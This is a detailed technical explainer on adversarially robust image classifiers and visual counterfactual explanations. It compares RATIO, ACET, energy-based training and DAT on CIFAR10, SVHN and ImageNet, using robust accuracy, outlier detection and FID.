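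| | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the grain relative to the outline | 200 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 99.9996% | 97.7% |
| Robust accuracy, l2-radius 0.5 | 0% | 84% |
| Shortest flip from (1, 0.02): change in outline | −0.0001 | −1.0 |
| Shortest flip from (1, 0.02): change in grain | −0.025 | −0.04 |
| Result of a search with budget 2 | (0.99, −1.98) | (−1.00, −0.06) |

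*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves that the shortest flip runs along the weights for any linear boundary. This still holds after adversarial training, but the weights now point almost entirely along the outline, so a person comparing the two pictures would see the outline fade to nothing. The changed picture is then halfway between the classes, which is a reason to search with a larger budget than the flip requires. With a budget of 2, the outline reverses completely and looks like that of a typical negative image. The grain ends up three times too strong, but it is still far fainter than the outline.

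About 16 per cent of images have an outline so weak that the attacker can still reverse the decision with a change no longer than 0.5. Even in these images the change consists of outline, so a viewer can tell what the classifier responded to. The direction of the change makes the explanation readable more than its length does.

The loss of accuracy comes from the data, so a better classifier could not avoid it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this for a similar example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. One feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time, and many others are each only weakly related to the label but together predict it almost perfectly. The attacker can shift every feature by twice the average size of the weak ones. Any classifier that is right on at least 99 per cent of unaltered inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most 19 per cent. Because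 the attacker's l-infinity budget allows it to shift all features at once, adversarial training of a linear classifier drives the weak features' weights to exactly zero.

They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The ordinary classifier put weight even on pixels that had almost nothing to do with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by the budget. For neural networks, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a similar result on artificial data containing robust and non-robust features. Ordinary training relies on the non-robust features, and adversarial training learns the robust ones. In all these cases, somebody has decided in advance which features the data contain, but photographs don't come with a list of their features.

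### The first pictures

To see what their robust networks responded to, Tsipras and colleagues ran the usual attack with a much larger l2-radius than in training and looked at the resulting images. They discovered that the changes were recognisable. For CIFAR10, they trained with a radius of 0.314 and attacked with 4.7. For Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet photographs into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect, they trained with a radius of 1 and attacked with 40.

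Tsipras and colleagues altered photographs to increase the classifier's loss on the correct class, without choosing a target class. On ordinary networks, the result looked like a noisy copy of the photograph. On robust networks, it took on features of another class and could often pass for a member of it. The researchers also mention that Ross and Doshi-Velez, who penalised large gradients during training, had earlier seen targeted adversarial examples of digits and letters resemble the target class.

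Some defended networks appear robust only because their gradients are useless to an attacker. The pictures made that explanation less likely here, because following the gradients produced sensible changes to the images.

Santurkar and colleagues then chose the target class, which turns the attack into a counterfactual search. They used randomly selected test photographs and no generative model, and the results resembled the target classes. The same procedure turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges, and filled in missing parts of photographs. It also turned sketches by a graduate student with no art training into fairly realistic animals.

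These pictures are weaker evidence about counterfactual explanations than they may appear. For the targeted examples on Restricted ImageNet, the network was trained at radius 3.5, but the search had a budget of 300. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart, so the budget hardly required the result to stay near the original. The experiment shows that the gradients of a robust network lead towards visible features of the target class, but not that a small change is enough to display them.

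Visible features may also be only part of what changed. Santurkar and colleagues generated ImageNet pictures from random starting points and scored 259 on the Inception Score, against 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. That score rewards pictures that a standard network classifies with confidence. Their FID was much worse, at 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that their pictures are "essentially adversarial examples", which tend to fool other networks as well. If so, a picture with convincing fur and ears may influence other classifiers partly through changes that nobody can see.

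A network adversarially trained with an l-infinity ball to tell horses from zebras did not turn zebras into plausible horses. It seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. The resulting images are useless as pictures of horses, but a developer can learn more from them than from many of the successful ones. Robust training had removed the invisible cues, but the network could still use a visible one that has nothing to do with horses.

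### Beyond the trained ball

If robust training succeeds for a given photograph, no perturbation of length 0.5 or less changes the classifier's decision. Every image that the network assigns to another class is then more than 0.5 away from the photograph, but this doesn't determine what those images look like. The objective therefore guarantees less than Santurkar and colleagues claim when they write that robust training "ensures that changes in the model's predictions correspond to salient input changes".

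The difference is not even guaranteed to be visible. On CIFAR10, a pattern that shifts every value by 0.03, about eight steps out of 255, has an l2-length of 1.7. That is more than three times the training radius, so the objective does not directly forbid a decision that depends on such a pattern. The two-feature classifier can't rely on a pattern like this because only the outline remains once it stops using the grain, but an image with 3,072 values has many other directions that a classifier could use.

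The guarantee also does not hold for every photograph. The network that Augustin and colleagues trained at radius 0.5 had a robust accuracy of 70.4 per cent at that radius on CIFAR10 test images. The remaining images include some that the network classified correctly until an attack within that radius changed its decision. At radius 1.0, which training had not covered, robust accuracy fell to 38.2 per cent, so robustness carried over only partly to the larger distance.

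The counterfactual search goes even further. Augustin and colleagues trained at 0.25 or 0.5 and searched at radii up to 3. Boreiko and colleagues searched at 2.5 on networks mostly trained at 0.5. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a ball of radius 0.5 fills about one part in $10^{2147}$ of a ball of radius 2.5 in 3,072 dimensions, so almost every image the search could return lies outside the range of the training attack.

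Training with the larger ball would not close the gap. As Tsipras and colleagues note, perturbations of the size they used for their pictures can change the true class, and nobody can train a network to call a convincing cat a dog. In the two-feature example, no linear classifier has a robust accuracy much above 50 per cent once the attacker's budget reaches 1, the distance at which the outline of a typical image disappears. Adversarial training needs a ball in which the true class stays the same, but a counterfactual that is not an adversarial example has to show a different class, so the guarantee cannot cover the pictures that matter most. People have to look at those pictures to judge whether they are meaningful.

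The changes are often recognisable features of the target class. In the CIFAR10 counterfactuals of Augustin and colleagues, cats gain pointed ears, cars gain wheels and deer gain antlers, with such features beginning to appear at a radius of 1.0. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect under randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have gradients that make sense to people, and the networks became more robust. Since training for either property tends to produce the other, the two probably have a common cause.

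In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give the most developed account of that cause. They assume that real images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and they split the gradient at each image into a part along the manifold and a part pointing off it. They prove that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the network's sensitivity that comes from off-manifold noise. So if a network responds little to changes that lead away from real images, its gradient must lead towards other real images. Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions, but the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so the off-manifold part should shrink first. It did in their measurements on CIFAR10, and the gradients looked most like those of a diffusion model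 at an intermediate strength of robust training. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that robust training has this effect, and the theorem covers tiny perturbations, not a search of length 2.5. A further difficulty is that the grain belongs to real images as much as the outline does, so a gradient along it can stay on the manifold and still mean nothing to a viewer. Zaher and colleagues nevertheless cite this account in 2026 as the reason robust networks provide a good measure of distance between images.

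Some robust networks also produce poor counterfactuals. Boreiko and colleagues tested RST-s, a CIFAR10 network trained only with random noise, which had a robust accuracy of 71.4 per cent at l2-radius 0.5. Its counterfactuals reached high confidence in the target class through minimal changes that showed little of that class. PAT, a network trained against perturbations limited by a perceptual distance, had a robust accuracy of 62.4 per cent, but its counterfactuals had strong artefacts. Unlike an ordinary network, both resist small attacks well, so their poor counterfactuals must come from how they behave further from the original image.

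In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise instead of a photograph and changed it until a network was more than 90 per cent confident that it belonged to a chosen CIFAR10 class. They did this for 18 networks, from an ordinary one to some of the most robust available. For a network with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent in an l-infinity-ball of radius 8/255, the results were unrecognisable for all ten classes. For a network with 60 per cent robust accuracy, a dog and a horse were recognisable, and for one with 71 per cent, a deer was too. The other images still looked like noise, although the networks were more confident about them than the 60 to 70 per cent that is typical of robust networks on real photographs they classify correctly.

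Salvatore and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which confidently classified images vary. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Robust training thus rules out most of the meaningless images that an ordinary network classifies confidently, but a great many remain.

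A counterfactual search has an easier task because it starts from a real photograph and stays fairly close to it. The visible features in a VCE are partly due to that starting point. Adversarial training helps much less when the search starts from an image unlike any in the training data, so Augustin and colleagues also train on out-of-distribution images.

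## Adding adversarial training on out-of-distribution images

A CIFAR10 network has to divide its confidence among ten classes even when the picture shows something else, such as a teapot. Ideally, it would then give each class 10 per cent. Adversarial training does not train the network to do this, because every image it uses belongs to one of the ten classes. Augustin and colleagues tested networks on six kinds of image from outside CIFAR10, including house numbers, photographs of classrooms and random noise. Their ordinary network's confidence in its top class averaged 62.0 per cent. For a network adversarially trained at radius 0.5, the average was still 55.8 per cent.

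They then ran the counterfactual search from out-of-distribution images, targeting the class in which the network was already most confident. The adversarially trained network produced good pictures of the class once the budget was large enough, but its confidence was already very high at much smaller budgets, where no feature of the class was visible. If a network can be 95 per cent confident without any such feature, then 95 per cent confidence in a VCE does not show that the visible changes raised it. This also matters for searches that start from ordinary photographs, because they pass through images that clearly belong to neither class on the way from one to the other.

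### From outlier exposure to RATIO

The obvious remedy is to include images of no known class in training and to penalise confidence on them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich call this outlier exposure. It needs a loss that compares the network's confidences $\hat p$ with any desired distribution $q$ over the $K$ classes:

$$L(q,\hat p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{K}q_j\log\hat p_j$$

For a labelled image, the desired distribution is $\mathbf e_y$, which puts all the probability on the correct class $y$, and the loss is the usual $-\log\hat p_y$. For an outlier, the desired distribution is $\mathbf 1/K$, which gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is lowest, at 2.30, when every class gets 10 per cent. It is 4.15 when one class gets 91 per cent and the others get 1 per cent each.

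Outlier exposure reduced the average confidence on outliers to 31.9 per cent without lowering accuracy on CIFAR10. But like ordinary training, it trains only on the images themselves and not on slightly changed versions of them, so an attacker can make the network confident again by changing an outlier slightly.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf therefore proposed adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), which enforces low confidence in a whole ball around each outlier. For every outlier, an attack first looks for the point in the ball where the network is most confident, and training then lowers the confidence there. ACET treats the labelled images as ordinary training does. RATIO, the method of Augustin and colleagues, attacks both kinds of image:

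$$\min_f\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{in}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_i}L(\mathbf e_y,\hat p(z))\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim p_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_2\le\epsilon_o}L(\mathbf 1/K,\hat p(z))\Big]$$

Here $f$ is the network, $p_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of labelled training images and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of outliers. The attack may move a labelled image $x$ to any $z within distance $\epsilon_i$, and an outlier to any $z$ within distance $\epsilon_o$. The weight $\lambda$ represents how common outliers will be, relative to images of the known classes, when the classifier is used. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives plain adversarial training, $\epsilon_i=0$ gives ACET, and $\epsilon_i=\epsilon_o=0$ gives outlier exposure.

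The ball around an outlier can be larger than the one around a labelled image, because an outlier has no correct class that a larger change might destroy. It must still be small enough that the attack cannot turn the outlier into a convincing member of some class, or training would penalise justified confidence. On CIFAR10, Augustin and colleagues set $\epsilon_o$ to 1.0, about the distance at which class features begin to appear in their counterfactuals, and they doubt that anyone should enforce robustness beyond it.

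ACET alone was hard to train. On CIFAR10, a ResNet50 network repeatedly ended up with nearly equal confidence in all ten classes, even on CIFAR10 test images. The researchers had to use the smaller ResNet18 instead, and on CIFAR100 they could not train a usable ACET network. RATIO did not have this problem, apparently because its attacks on labelled images stabilised training.

### Data, radii and a withdrawn dataset

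Augustin and colleagues trained RATIO networks on SVHN, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and Restricted ImageNet. They used $\epsilon_i=0.25$ or $0.5$ and $\epsilon_o=1$ for the first three datasets, which have small images, and $\epsilon_i=1.75$ or $3.5$ and $\epsilon_o=7$ for the larger images of Restricted ImageNet. Each CIFAR10 training step used 128 labelled images and 128 outliers. They attacked the labelled images with seven gradient steps and the outliers with 20 at first and 40 by the end, so most of the extra computation went into the outliers.

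The outliers for Restricted ImageNet came from the ImageNet classes that it leaves out. For the other datasets, they came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures from internet search engines that served as a stand-in for all natural images. In summer 2020, its creators at MIT and New York University took the collection offline and asked researchers to delete their copies. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, it contained racist and sexist labels and pornographic pictures taken without consent. The creators explained that they had gathered the pictures automatically, and that the pictures were too numerous and too small for people to check reliably (quoted in The Next Web, 2020).

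RATIO does not use the labels of its outliers, so the slurs were not used in training, but anyone repeating the experiments has to use other images to respect the request. *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still takes its CIFAR outliers from the withdrawn collection.

### Results on CIFAR10

The outlier AUC measures how well confidence separates known classes from outliers. It is the probability that the network is more confident about a random CIFAR10 test image than about a random outlier. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. For the worst-case AUC, an attack first raises the confidence on each outlier as far as it can within an l2-ball of radius 1.0. A stronger attack might raise it further, so the worst-case figures are upper bounds, like those for robust accuracy.

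| Training (l2-radius on labelled images) | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2-radius 0.5 | Outlier AUC | Worst-case outlier AUC | Mean confidence on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 1.6% | 62.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 8.7% | 31.9% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 94.7% | 81.9% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial (0.25) | 94.0% | 65.0% | 92.7% | 42.0% | 55.2% |
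| Adversarial (0.5) | 90.8% | 70.4% | 88.9% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| RATIO (0.25) | 93.5% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 84.3% | 33.9% |
| RATIO (0.5) | 91.1% | 73.3% | 95.6% | 83.6% | 31.9% |

RATIO at radius 0.25 is as robust as adversarial training at 0.5 and misclassifies fewer unaltered images. The two methods differ more on outliers. After an attack, the network with plain adversarial training at 0.25 is usually more confident about an outlier than about a real CIFAR10 image.

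Two of the six outlier sets are noise, so the averages make the separation look somewhat easier than it is with photographs. With CIFAR100 images as outliers, the worst-case AUC was 73.0 per cent for RATIO at 0.25 and 48.5 per cent for adversarial training at 0.5. This is a large improvement, but in the worst case RATIO still ranks more than a quarter of the pairs of in-distribution and outlier images wrongly.

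The table gives confidences after temperature calibration. Before calibration, RATIO is underconfident on CIFAR10 images because half of its training images are outliers, on which the network is trained to give low confidence. Augustin and colleagues confirmed this by mixing the test images with an equal number of randomly labelled outliers. The uncalibrated RATIO network's calibration error fell from 20.0 to 6.6 per cent, while that of the network adversarially trained at 0.5 rose from 1.1 to 24.2 per cent.

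RATIO also improved outlier detection on the other datasets, but its effect on accuracy varied. On Restricted ImageNet, RATIO and adversarial training at 1.75 both classified 95.5 per cent of test images correctly, and RATIO raised robust accuracy at radius 3.5 from 36.7 to 43.0 per cent. On CIFAR100, RATIO at 0.25 was 74.4 per cent accurate, compared with 75.8 per cent for adversarial training and 81.5 per cent for the ordinary network.

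### What changes in the counterfactuals

For CIFAR10 test images, the counterfactuals of RATIO at 0.25 look much like those of adversarial training at 0.5, as expected, since the two networks are about equally robust around such images. In one published example, however, only RATIO produced a realistic horse's head.

The results on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, are more informative. RATIO and adversarial training had similar robust accuracies at radius 0.25 (64.8 and 63.0 per cent), but RATIO produced legible digits where the adversarially trained network produced many distortions. ACET also produced good digits, although its robust accuracy was only 28.8 per cent. Training on out-of-distribution images therefore seems to improve the counterfactuals in a way that robust accuracy on test images does not measure. On CIFAR100, RATIO's counterfactuals were often better than those of adversarial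 training, and on Restricted ImageNet there was no clear winner. RATIO's developers judged the quality of all these counterfactuals by eye.

When the search starts from an outlier, the methods differ mainly in their confidence. RATIO, ACET and adversarial training can all turn a CIFAR10 outlier into something recognisable, but with RATIO the confidence usually starts low and climbs as the features of the class appear. On SVHN, the pictures differ too, and RATIO's digits were the clearest. In a few searches on ACET's network, the confidence stayed low over the whole range of budgets. That is reasonable if no digit can be drawn within the budget, and the viewer can see from the low confidence that the search has failed.

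### Why outliers help on ordinary images

Surprisingly, training a network to have low confidence on images that belong to no class also makes it more robust on images of dogs and trucks. Augustin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, by training on attacked outliers, the network learns to ignore patterns that belong to no class, and this carries over to the labelled images. Second, the outliers add training images, which reduces overfitting. In plain adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then declines, but with RATIO it was highest at the end of training.

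The best evidence for the first reason is that ACET reached 52.3 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR10 even though its training included no attacks on CIFAR10 images. In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) studied a method they describe as practically identical to RATIO and worked out the idea for a simple linear classifier.

The two-feature example illustrates their argument. In it, an ordinary classifier has the score $4u+800v$ for outline $u$ and grain $v$. Suppose that outliers have no outline, so $u$ is about 0, but have the same grain as the training images, around +0.02 or −0.02. Their scores are then about 16 or −16, so the classifier is almost completely confident in one class. Outliers should score 0, and the classifier can achieve this for both kinds of outlier only by giving the grain no weight, though it can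 keep the outline's weight at 4.

If an attacker may also alter the outliers, the weight of the outline, the robust feature, shrinks too, because the attacker can add a faint outline to them. Lee and colleagues show that it shrinks more slowly than the weights of the non-robust features. If the non-robust features have an average size of $\eta$ in the outliers and the attack shifts every feature by $a$, the expected gradient is about $a/2$ for the outline's weight and $(\eta+a)/2$ for the others. Training on labelled images can then restore the outline's weight.

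The derivation assumes that outliers share the non-robust features of the training images, which is not obvious. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained CIFAR10 networks with outliers that have little to do with CIFAR10: house numbers, characters from *The Simpsons* and product photographs of clothes. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack in an l-infinity-ball of radius 8/255 rose from 50.4 per cent to between 53.3 and 53.9 per cent. They kept the batch size fixed by replacing half of the labelled images in each step with outliers, so the gain did not come from larger batches. Larger batches could explain RATIO's gain, because RATIO used 256 images per step while plain adversarial training used 128.

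The gain depends heavily on the attack, however. With outliers from Tiny Images, Lee and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 49.9 to 56.8 per cent under a 100-step PGD attack, but only from 48.3 to 50.0 under AutoAttack, a combination of four stronger attacks. Augustin and colleagues used AutoAttack throughout, so their gain of 5.5 points at radius 0.25 is not due to a weak test. But on SVHN the gain was 1.8 points at radius 0.25 and 0.3 at 0.5, perhaps because the network can so easily tell Tiny Images from house numbers that it learns little from them.

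Later figures are even less favourable. Yin and colleagues report that, with a wide residual network, RATIO reached 76.3 per cent on CIFAR10, against 75.7 for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR100 the two were level at about 47.8 per cent. The mechanism is plausible, and ACET's robustness is hard to explain without it, but RATIO cannot be relied on to improve robustness on ordinary images, so the case for it rests on its behaviour around outliers.

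### Where RATIO fails

Augustin and colleagues describe failures in their appendix. On CIFAR10, the confidence sometimes shifts from "car" to "truck" between two images that a person can hardly tell apart. RATIO is confident about some outliers from the start, although they show no class features. For others, its confidence rises to 100 per cent as the image is changed, but the image remains meaningless. RATIO is meant to prevent such unfounded confidence, and it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

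Most of the failures on CIFAR100 involve the classes "girl", "woman", "boy" and "man", whose counterfactuals show distorted figures. This is probably because the outliers came from Tiny Images, which contains many pictures of people. The classifier was thus trained to predict "woman" with high confidence on some pictures and to give all hundred classes equal probability on very similar ones. Using the method requires checking that the outliers don't show objects or people from the training classes.

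On Restricted ImageNet, the new features often look like a transparent layer over the original image, and a picture may gain several dogs' heads instead of one dog. The researchers attribute this to the l2-distance, which favours many small changes over a few strong ones. When the target was "fish", a person sometimes appeared as well, because the training photographs often show anglers with their catch. The result is a poor picture of a fish, but it correctly shows that the network had learned to associate people with fish.

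### Other training objectives with the same aim

RATIO tells the network what to do with outliers but does not teach it what real images look like. The joint energy-based model (JEM) of Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues, which is slightly older, attempts the latter. Adding the same number to all logits leaves the softmax confidences unchanged, so ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits. JEM uses this level to express how probable the image itself is:

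$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_{y=1}^{K}e^{f_y(x)}$$

Here $E(x)$ is the energy, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same confidences as logits of 14, 12 and 10, but the energy is −4.1 in the first case and −14.1 in the second, so the second image is far more probable under the model. Training combines the usual classification loss with a term that lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images generated by the network. To generate these images, the algorithm starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. This sampling is slow and often makes training unstable.

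Grathwohl and colleagues had reported that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images, but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. A published JEM network had a mean confidence of 69.7 per cent on outliers, higher than their ordinary network's, and a worst-case AUC of 14.6 per cent. Its robust accuracy was 40.5 per cent and its counterfactuals had strong artefacts. Confidence is the right measure to test for counterfactuals because the search maximises it, although JEM's energy might have separated the outliers better.

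Several groups have since combined JEM with adversarial training. In *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, Korst and Asadulaev (2022) trained JEM++, a faster variant of JEM, on adversarial examples. Training became more stable, and the FID of generated CIFAR10 images improved from 48.3 to 41.2.

In *Your Classifier Can Do More*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an attack that searches near an image for the one whose energy exceeds the original's by the most, and then trained the model to reduce the difference. The best version classified 90.4 per cent of CIFAR10 test images correctly, with a robust accuracy of about 66 per cent under AutoAttack in an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255. On CIFAR100, its standard accuracy was 68.3 per cent and its robust accuracy 35.6 per cent. A second version reached 63.0 and 32.4 per cent on a hundred ImageNet classes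 at 64 by 64 pixels.

In Jiang and colleagues' main CIFAR10 comparison, the best competing method reached 55.5 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. Plain adversarial training in their own set-up reached 63.0 per cent before training collapsed, and adding the energy terms raised this to 64.6, so those terms account for little of the lead. They improved image generation much more, lowering the FID from 173.5 to 39.7. The supplement to the conference version, *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2026), also contains an unexplained result. Attacks computed on a different network reduced accuracy to about 39 per cent, although direct attacks, which should be stronger, left it at 64.5. The perturbations from the other network may have been larger, but the supplement does not give their size. None of these experiments tested counterfactuals.

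*Counterfactual Training*, by Altmeyer and colleagues, trains the network with counterfactuals and uses no outliers. In each round, the algorithm takes some training examples, picks a random target class for each and runs a counterfactual search. If the search reaches the target, training raises the energy of the finished counterfactual and lowers that of a real example of the target class, which discourages the network from accepting unrealistic counterfactuals. Intermediate points in the search that are still very close to the original serve as adversarial examples with the original label, so adversarial training adds almost no computation.

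Altmeyer and colleagues tested this on four artificial datasets, four tables of personal or housing data and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Their main measure is the average l1-distance from a counterfactual to real examples of its target class. Compared with ordinary training, this distance fell by 58.9 per cent on the artificial dataset that improved most and by about 10 per cent on three of the tables. On MNIST, the only image dataset, it fell by 6.4 per cent, and a second measure was too noisy to show any effect. The digits in the published example look better, and the networks became more robust, but so far there is little reason to expect the method to work on photographs.

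For photographs, the strongest successor is the dual adversarial training (DAT) of Yin and colleagues. Like RATIO, it combines adversarial training on labelled images with an attack that starts from outliers. RATIO keeps the attacked outlier within a small ball and demands equal confidences there. DAT lets the attack run for 40 or 50 steps without such a limit, always towards lower energy, so that the outlier comes to resemble a real image. The network then has to tell the result $x'$ from a real image $x$:

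$$-\,\mathbb E_x\big[\log\sigma(-E(x))\big]-\mathbb E_{x'}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x'))\big)\big],\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The loss is small when real images have low energy and the altered outliers have high energy. As the network improves, the attack has to produce more realistic images to lower the energy, and the same gradients later guide the counterfactual search.

Yin and colleagues compared the resulting counterfactuals with RATIO's by computing the FID between the counterfactuals for each class and real images of that class. RATIO needed a budget of 8 to reach an average confidence of 89 per cent, with an FID of 43.2. DAT reached a similar confidence at a budget of 4, with an FID of 25.5, so its counterfactuals were closer to the originals and more realistic. DAT also worked on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, where the best network had an accuracy of 75.8 per cent and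 a robust accuracy of 56.4 per cent at l2-radius 3.

DAT produces more realistic counterfactuals than RATIO, but its accuracy on CIFAR100 was at most 65.8 per cent, compared with 71.6 for RATIO. It was also overconfident on CIFAR100 and ImageNet, and generally worse than RATIO at detecting outliers. RATIO is therefore still preferable where low confidence has to warn the user that an image shows none of the known classes.

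## How much robustness is needed, and of which kind

Adversarial training requires choosing the size of the ball around each training image and the norm that defines it. Boreiko and colleagues varied the size and norm in the appendices of their paper and compared several training methods. They used FID to score the counterfactuals of fourteen CIFAR10 networks and six ImageNet networks.

### Scoring the counterfactuals

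The comparison used 10,000 counterfactuals per network, made from test photographs. The target was the class that an ensemble of all the compared networks ranked second, so every network had the same targets. A car, for example, might have to become a truck. A second set started from out-of-distribution images and targeted the ensemble's first choice. The l2 searches could move at most 2.5 from the starting image on CIFAR10 and 12 on ImageNet. The final score is the average of the two sets' FIDs.

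The second set offsets FID's bias towards images that have barely changed. Boreiko and colleagues chose equal weights only because the average best matched their impression of quality when they inspected the images. They also warn against comparing these scores with those of image generators, because a VCE is an altered image, not a random sample.

On test photographs, the ordinary ImageNet network had almost as good an FID as the l2-robust one when the search used the l1.5-distance (9.4 against 8.4), although its counterfactuals showed no features of the target classes. FID does not measure whether a picture shows its target class, so a cougar that should have become a cheetah but still looks like a cougar counts as realistic. When the same network's search used the l2-distance, the FID rose to 20.0, presumably because the noise was strong enough to disturb the features that FID measures.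 A low FID on test photographs is therefore a good sign only if the pictures have visibly changed.

### Seven existing networks for CIFAR10

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2-radius 0.5 | FID from test photographs | FID from outliers | Average FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M | Ordinary | 97.4% | 0.0% | 55.4 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| HenC | Against common corruptions | 95.8% | 0.1% | 37.9 | 67.2 | 52.6 |
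| GU | Adversarial, l2, with extra data | 94.7% | 81.7% | 15.8 | 53.9 | 34.9 |
| PAT | Adversarial, perceptual distance | 82.4% | 62.4% | 18.8 | 49.0 | 33.9 |
| RST-s | Random noise | 87.9% | 71.4% | 10.3 | 50.7 | 30.5 |
| GU+FT | GU, fine-tuned for several norms | 90.8% | 79.2% | 11.9 | 41.2 | 26.7 |
| RATIO | Adversarial, l2, with outliers | 94.0% | 79.9% | 12.2 | 26.0 | 19.1 |

The FIDs are for l2-counterfactuals. BiT-M and HenC produced no meaningful counterfactuals, so robustness to accidental damage such as blur cannot replace robustness to adversarial attacks.

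RST-s has the best score on test photographs because it hardly changes them. Its average is also better than GU's, although Boreiko and colleagues placed GU among the three best networks after looking at the images, and found little of the target class in those from RST-s. Averaging has therefore only partly removed the bias. The outlier scores do not match this visual ranking either, since PAT also scores better there than GU despite its strong artefacts. Differences of a few points in this table mean little, but the gap between the ordinary network and the robust ones is far larger.

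The simple two-feature classifier does not explain why RST-s fails. If that classifier is trained on images with random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each feature, the best weights are 2 for the outline and 0.08 for the grain. The ratio of grain to outline is 0.04, the same as after adversarial training, so random noise should work just as well. In a deep network, however, the gradient can change direction as the search moves away from the photograph, and the search goes well beyond the radius of 0.5 at which RST-s proved robust.

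GU and GU+FT allow a cleaner comparison, because they are the same network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning lowered both accuracy and l2-robust accuracy, yet the counterfactuals improved, visibly and by FID on both sets, so their quality evidently depends on more than high l2-robustness. Fine-tuning also raised robustness to l1-perturbations, from 33.4 to 58.0 per cent at radius 12.

### Did RATIO have an advantage?

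RATIO has the best average, but its whole lead comes from the outliers. On test photographs it is level with GU+FT.

The one outlier that Boreiko and colleagues show from their CIFAR10 comparison comes from 80 Million Tiny Images, which also supplied RATIO's training outliers. The rest of the outlier set probably has the same source. If so, the comparison tested RATIO on the kind of outlier it was trained on. That training penalised confidence within a distance of 1.0 of such images, so the search had to add more to them before the network became confident. RATIO is designed to have this effect, but the benefit may be smaller on outliers unlike those used in training. Starting from house numbers or classrooms would have settled the question, but the comparison includes no such test.

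The score of 19.1 is therefore weak evidence that RATIO gives better explanations of ordinary photographs than multiple-norm fine-tuning. Augustin and colleagues also obtained legible digits from SVHN test images, which is better evidence that training on outliers helps because those searches did not start from outliers.

Other changes to training can matter too. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) compared two robust classifiers, an ordinary softmax classifier and a generative one that models the images of each class. The generative classifier's counterfactuals had a lower FID under several search settings.

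### Radius and norm

The seven networks above differ in size, data and training method, so Boreiko and colleagues also trained seven networks of one small architecture, PreActResNet-18, and varied only the training ball. The FIDs are again for l2-counterfactuals with a budget of 2.5.

| Training ball | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2-radius 0.5 | FID from test photographs | FID from outliers | Average FID |
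|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2, 0.1 | 91.6% | 61.8% | 21.3 | 47.2 | 34.3 |
| l2, 0.25 | 90.8% | 66.5% | 18.2 | 44.7 | 31.4 |
| l2, 0.5 | 88.8% | 68.6% | 16.3 | 47.1 | 31.7 |
| l2, 0.75 | 84.8% | 67.7% | 15.0 | 49.6 | 32.3 |
| l2, 1.0 | 80.6% | 65.3% | 13.7 | 50.1 | 31.9 |
| l1, 12 | 87.1% | 64.9% | 20.1 | 48.7 | 34.4 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 82.8% | 59.9% | 20.2 | 60.7 | 40.5 |

Judging by eye, the researchers found a radius of 0.1 too small. The pictures for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 looked alike, and artefacts became more common at 1.0. The average FID differs little between radii from 0.25 to 1.0 because, as the radius grows, the score improves on test photographs but worsens on outliers. A network trained with a larger radius probably needs a larger change to the image before it predicts a new class, so a budget of 2.5 would no longer be enough to turn an outlier into a convincing picture.

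Accuracy is a clearer reason to keep the radius small. It falls by ten points as the radius grows from 0.25 to 1.0, and the pictures do not improve. For images of this size, a radius between 0.25 and 0.5 seems sensible.

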